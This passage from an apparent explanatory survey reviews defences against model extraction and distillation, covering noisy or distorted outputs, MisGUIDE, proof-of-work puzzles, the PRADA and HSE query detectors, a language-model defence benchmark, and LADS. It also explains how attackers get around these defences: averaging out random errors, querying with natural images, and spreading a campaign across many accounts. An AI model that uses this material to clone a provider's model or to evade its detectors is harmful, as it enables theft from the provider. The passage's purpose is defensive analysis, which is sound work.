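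A provider can instead keep the probabilities but distort them. Some methods do this without changing the top class, so customers still get the right label. But an attacker can ignore the distorted values and train on the top class alone, so such a defence can't harm the clone more than returning only labels would. *MisGUIDE* notes that distorting probabilities has no effect when the service returns only labels.

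The provider can also train the model to give less information in its outputs. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 defence in which Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a model to spread its remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes. A clone then can't learn from the victim's outputs that a blurry cat is more like a dog than a truck. This should weaken attacks such as E3, which rely on the small probabilities, but not attacks that use only hard labels.

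### What random errors do to the budget

Another option is to return a wrong label at random some of the time. Pei and colleagues, who developed QEDG, give a theorem that limits how much this can help. Suppose a learning method can copy the victim from *q* perfect answers, to within a chosen error, with a probability of failure of at most $\delta$. If each answer is instead wrong with probability at most *p*, and *p* is below one half, an attacker can get an equally good copy, with a probability of failure of at most $2\delta$, using

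$$Q=\frac{8}{(1-2p)^2}\;q\,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

queries. The proof imagines an attacker who sends every input *R* times and takes the most common answer. The probability that this majority is wrong for a given input is at most $e^{-R(1-2p)^2/8}$. With *q* inputs, the probability that any majority is wrong is at most *q* times as large. Setting that product equal to $\delta$ and solving for *R* gives

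$$R=\frac{8}{(1-2p)^2}\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

and multiplying by *q* gives the total. The other $\delta$ allows for the learning method failing even with correct labels. The table shows how the bound grows, with *R* worked out for *q* = 1,000 and $\delta$ = 0.05.

| Error rate (*p*) | Bound relative to no errors | Queries per input (*R*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 80 |
| 10% | 1.56 | 124 |
| 25% | 4 | 317 |
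| 40% | 25 | 1,981 |

The bound is loose. In the first row, which has no errors, one query per input is enough, but the formula gives 80. The middle column therefore compares two upper bounds, and the number of queries actually needed could grow faster or slower with noise than it suggests.

The same bound appears in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018), which also reports experiments on linear classifiers. Copying a classifier with 64 input features took 900 queries without noise and 36,546 when 40% of the labels were wrong. That is about 41 times as many, although the two attacks used different learning methods. At the paper's price of $0.0001 per query, the cost rose from $0.09 to $3.65. With *q* = 900 and $\delta$ = 0.05, the bound gives almost 1.8 million queries.

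The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The errors have to be independent each time the attacker repeats a query.
- The error rate has to stay below one half for every input, not just on average.
- There has to be a learning method with a known *q* for the victim's type of model.

Data-free attacks on deep image classifiers have no such *q*, only experimental results. The theorem also doesn't really describe QEDG, which queries each generated image once. A deep clone might need far less repetition, because training already averages over many similar images. The printed proof also covers only two classes. With ten, the most common answer can be right even when most answers are wrong. For example, if the victim is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, each wrong class comes up less than 7% of the time.

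The theorem doesn't cover a defence that always gives the same wrong answer to the same input, because the error rate for that input is 100% and repeating the query reveals nothing. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* concludes that noise should depend on the input and the model. It tested a defence that draws a slightly different linear classifier for every query, so that errors are most common near the decision boundary. The best methods for choosing queries failed against this defence, but a simpler method that doesn't adapt its queries still copied the model.

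Adding random errors at a constant rate is a poor defence, because an attacker can average them out, while an honest customer normally asks once and gets the full error rate.

### Wrong answers to unfamiliar images

*MisGUIDE* tries to spare honest customers by giving wrong answers only to inputs that don't resemble the victim's training data. A separate network, which the provider has fine-tuned on that data, turns each image into a vector *h*. The defence then computes

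$$d(x)=\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma_c^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average vector of the training images in class *c* and $\Sigma_c$ describes how they spread around that average. A large value means that the image is far from every class. If it exceeds a threshold, the service returns a random answer with probability 0.7 and the victim's real answer otherwise.

The paper tested this defence on CIFAR-10 against two extraction attacks, DFME and DisGUIDE. It also tested an older defence, Adaptive Misinformation, which alters the answers to unfamiliar inputs but without the random choice.

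| | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | MisGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME clone, soft labels | 88.4% | 14.0% | 22.5% |
| DisGUIDE clone, soft labels | 94.2% | 13.4% | 24.3% |
| DisGUIDE clone, hard labels | 87.5% | 22.6% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy for honest customers | 95.5% | 77.2% | 91.8% |

MisGUIDE made all three clones nearly useless. Adaptive Misinformation harmed them even more, but it lowered accuracy for honest customers by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for MisGUIDE. Even a 3.7-point drop nearly doubles the error rate, from 4.5% to 8.2%. About one random answer in ten is right by chance, so the detector must have flagged at least 6% of the honest test images to cause this drop. Those images came from the same collection as the training data. Real customers' photographs would vary more, and the detector would probably flag a larger share of them.

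As published, MisGUIDE draws a new random answer each time an image is queried. A provider would do better to compute the answer from the image, so that repeating a query gives the same result.

### Making customers do work for each answer

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) leaves every answer correct but makes the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it can read one. The provider sends a string of characters, and the customer must find an ending that makes the string's hash, a fixed-length number computed by scrambling the text, start with *k* zero bits. This can only be done by trial and error and takes $2^k$ attempts on average, so each additional zero bit doubles the customer's work. The provider can check the solution with a single hash.

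The difficulty depends on how much an account has already learned. To estimate this, the provider trains several models on its own data and lets them vote on each query. A query on which they agree reveals little about the training data, while a split vote reveals more. The estimate uses the probability that the winning class would lose after the provider adds random noise to the votes, which is at most

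$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq i^*}\operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\frac{n_{i^*}-n_i}{2\sigma}\right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of votes for class *i*, $i^*$ is the winning class, $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, and erfc is the complementary error function, which falls quickly towards zero. With 100 models, two classes and $\sigma$ = 10, the formula gives about one in ten billion for a vote of 95 to 5 and 0.24 for a vote of 55 to 45. Images near the decision boundary, which many query-efficient attacks target, are the most likely to split the vote.

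In tests with eight attacks on four datasets, this measure accumulated up to seven times faster for attackers than for honest users. Dziedzic and colleagues set the puzzles so that honest users need less than twice as much computing time as before, while attackers need up to 100 times as much. Requiring six or seven more zero bits is enough to increase the computing time 100 times. An attacker who does the extra computation still gets an equally accurate clone. The honest users in these tests sent images from the same distribution as the training data, so an attacker with similar images would presumably get the easy puzzles too.

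### Detecting the attack in progress

A provider can also look for suspicious patterns across an account's queries. PRADA, a detector from 2019, measures the distances between queries and raises an alarm when their distribution differs from that expected of honest traffic. Thesia and Suthar found PRADA weak against DiMEx, their attack that searches Stable Diffusion for images near the decision boundary, and proposed a detector called HSE.

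HSE compares the victim's prediction for each image with those of several small models trained on parts of the same data, and flags the image if too few agree. It also measures how the victim's internal representation changes from one query to the next, $v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$, where $h_t$ is the representation of query *t*. HSE then averages the cosine of the angle between successive changes. A high average means that the representations keep moving in a similar direction, as they might during a search.

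Independent queries should average about −0.5, since a step to an unusual image is usually followed by a step back towards typical ones. Thesia and Suthar instead expect honest queries to average about 0 because they are independent. A provider can set the threshold from real traffic, so this discrepancy needn't harm the detector.

The test used DiMEx on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Attack success | Loss of accuracy for honest customers | Time per query |
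|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | – | 12.4 ms |
| PRADA | 61.2% | 2.1% | 45.1 ms |
| HSE, agreement check only | 55.4% | 0.8% | 13.8 ms |
| HSE, movement check only | 41.2% | 0.5% | 12.9 ms |
| HSE, both checks | 21.6% | 1.4% | 14.2 ms |

HSE looks much better than PRADA, with little effect on honest customers. However, the paper doesn't define "attack success", so the fall from 84.9% to 21.6% may not be a fall in the clone's accuracy. The undefended 84.9% doesn't match DiMEx's fidelity at any budget in the paper, but it is identical to the fidelity of another attack, BESA, with 100,000 hard labels. The paper also gives no detection rate and doesn't report how many queries DiMEx made before HSE flagged it, which is the most important number for an attack with a budget of 2,000.

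### Small budgets and natural images

Defences that multiply the cost of an attack deter much less when the query budget is small. Suppose noise made an attack need 25 times as many queries. At $0.001 per query, an attack that originally needed 20 million queries would go from $20,000 to $500,000, while one that needed 5,000 would go from $5 to $125. Similarly, if each query required a puzzle that took 20 seconds to solve, 20 million queries would keep one processor busy for nearly 13 years, but 5,000 would take 28 hours.

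MisGUIDE doesn't have this problem, because it assesses each image by how it looks, regardless of how many queries came before. Its detector can recognise unfamiliar photographs as well as images that resemble static. Given a CIFAR-100 photograph and a CIFAR-10 one, it rated the CIFAR-100 photograph as less familiar about 98% of the time. The paper also tested four attacks that use Knockoff Nets' method of querying with natural photographs, and their clones reached only 13.6% to 17.5% accuracy.

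Those results are encouraging, but they don't show how well MisGUIDE handles pictures of the victim's own classes. E3 favours ImageNet photographs whose class names resemble the victim's, and Shi and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the class names themselves. MisGUIDE's published tests include neither attack. A detector that rejected ordinary photographs of cats and trucks because they came from a different collection would also reject many from honest customers.

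Detectors that look for patterns across queries can't work until they have enough queries, and natural images make the patterns harder to find. Dziedzic and colleagues write that PRADA doesn't work against attacks that use only natural data, which fits its weak result against DiMEx. Defences that act on queries or answers also can't prevent what an attacker gains before the first query. Shi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 clone was already 80.6% accurate at that point.

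### Defences for language models

In a 2026 benchmark, Liu and colleagues tested ten defences with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the victim, allowing each attack 1,000 queries. The clones started as the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. They also found that larger query budgets don't reliably improve copies of language models.

Three of the defences are meant to make the victim's answers less useful for training a clone. ADS steers the victim towards words that should make a clone trained on them do worse on later tasks. Trace Rewriting rewrites the finished answer before releasing it. DOGe trains the output layer, the part that turns a model's internal values into word probabilities, so that a clone learns less from the model's answers. The table gives the clone's average accuracy on the benchmark's six tests.

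| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |

Only ADS against QEDKS made a difference of more than about one point. It also lowered fidelity from 0.142 to −0.074. DOGe lowered the score of SeqKD's clone by 1.1 points but slightly improved that of QEDKS's. The benchmark doesn't measure how much any of these defences lowers the quality of answers for honest users.

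These small effects don't prove that the defences are weak, because SeqKD failed to copy the victim even without a defence. Its clone had a fidelity of −0.019, so its answers resembled the victim's no more than unrelated text would.

Three other defences look for attacks in batches of 50 queries:

| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Honest batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
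| MMD | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 4 |
| SEAT | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |

MMD and SEAT flagged every QEDKS batch, including the first, so a provider could have stopped that attack after 5% of its budget. QEDKS is unusually easy to recognise because it expanded three seed questions into 997 templated and follow-up ones. The detectors almost never flagged SeqKD, which draws its questions from a fixed pool of mostly real user prompts. The false-alarm rates are very uncertain, because a detector that wrongly flagged half of all honest batches would still have a 6% chance of passing four in a row.

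The remaining four defences try to prove afterwards that a model is a copy, which can deter theft but doesn't change what a query is worth, and they performed poorly. Radioactivity hides a statistical signal in the answers. It gave strong evidence of copying in QEDKS's clone (a p-value of about 0.00000003 when the answers contained the signal), but the evidence was equally strong when they didn't, so a provider relying on it could accuse the wrong company. DuFFin compares a suspect's answers with the victim's, and it scored the real clone above a control model in only 2 of 12 pairs. One control, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, comes from the same family as the victim, which makes the test harder, but DuFFin also did badly against the others.

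### Attackers with many accounts

Puzzles that get harder with use and detectors that track an account's queries both rely on the attacker using one account. Diao and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic on large distillation campaigns that used many accounts and targeted a few valuable abilities, including reasoning, tool use and coding. Each account in such a campaign can look like an ordinary customer's.

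LADS, a proposed defence, makes the answers given to different accounts overlap. A language model or image generator uses random numbers to produce each answer, so the same request can give different results. LADS sorts requests into groups by meaning and counts how many requests each account has made in each group. The group and the count together determine the random numbers. If two accounts each ask their third question about quadratic equations, the provider uses the same random numbers for both, and the answers tend to be similar. A single account never gets the same random numbers twice, so its answers are as varied and as good as they would be without the defence.

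Suppose an attacker has *K* accounts that make *T* requests each. In the simplest case, with no prompts, every account gets the same *T* outputs. The usual bound on the gap between a clone's training error and its error on new data then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, instead of $1/\sqrt{KT}$ as it would with independent answers. With 50 accounts, this makes the bound about seven times larger.

With prompts, the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{NT}$, where *N* is the number of groups the attacker's requests fall into. The theory therefore guarantees a benefit only when there are far fewer groups than accounts. The image experiment had 50 accounts and about 250 groups, so its results fall outside that guarantee.

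In that experiment, an image generator trained on a million answers had an FID of 8.50 without LADS and 29.8 with it. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, and lower is better. The higher score came from a test with perfect grouping and fully shared random numbers. With 70% shared noise and 70% of requests in the right group, LADS raised FID only to 9.20.

For language models, Diao and colleagues simulated imperfect grouping by giving prompts in the same group the same random numbers 70% of the time:

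| Test | Clone | Before training | Ordinary answers | Answers with LADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.59% | 73.39% | 62.72% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.70% | 73.16% | 60.13% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.54% | 28.18% | 22.47% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.20% | 32.66% | 27.57% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.70% | 71.95% | 65.20% |

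LADS removed between 19% and 44% of what the clones gained from the victim's answers. Most of the defences in Liu and colleagues' benchmark had a smaller effect, though the victims, clones and amounts of data differ.

LADS would give less varied answers to honest organisations that send similar requests from many accounts, such as research groups running large evaluations. Diao and colleagues suggest giving these organisations separate access. LADS also can't protect an ordinary image classifier, which always gives the same answer to the same image because it uses no random numbers that could be shared.
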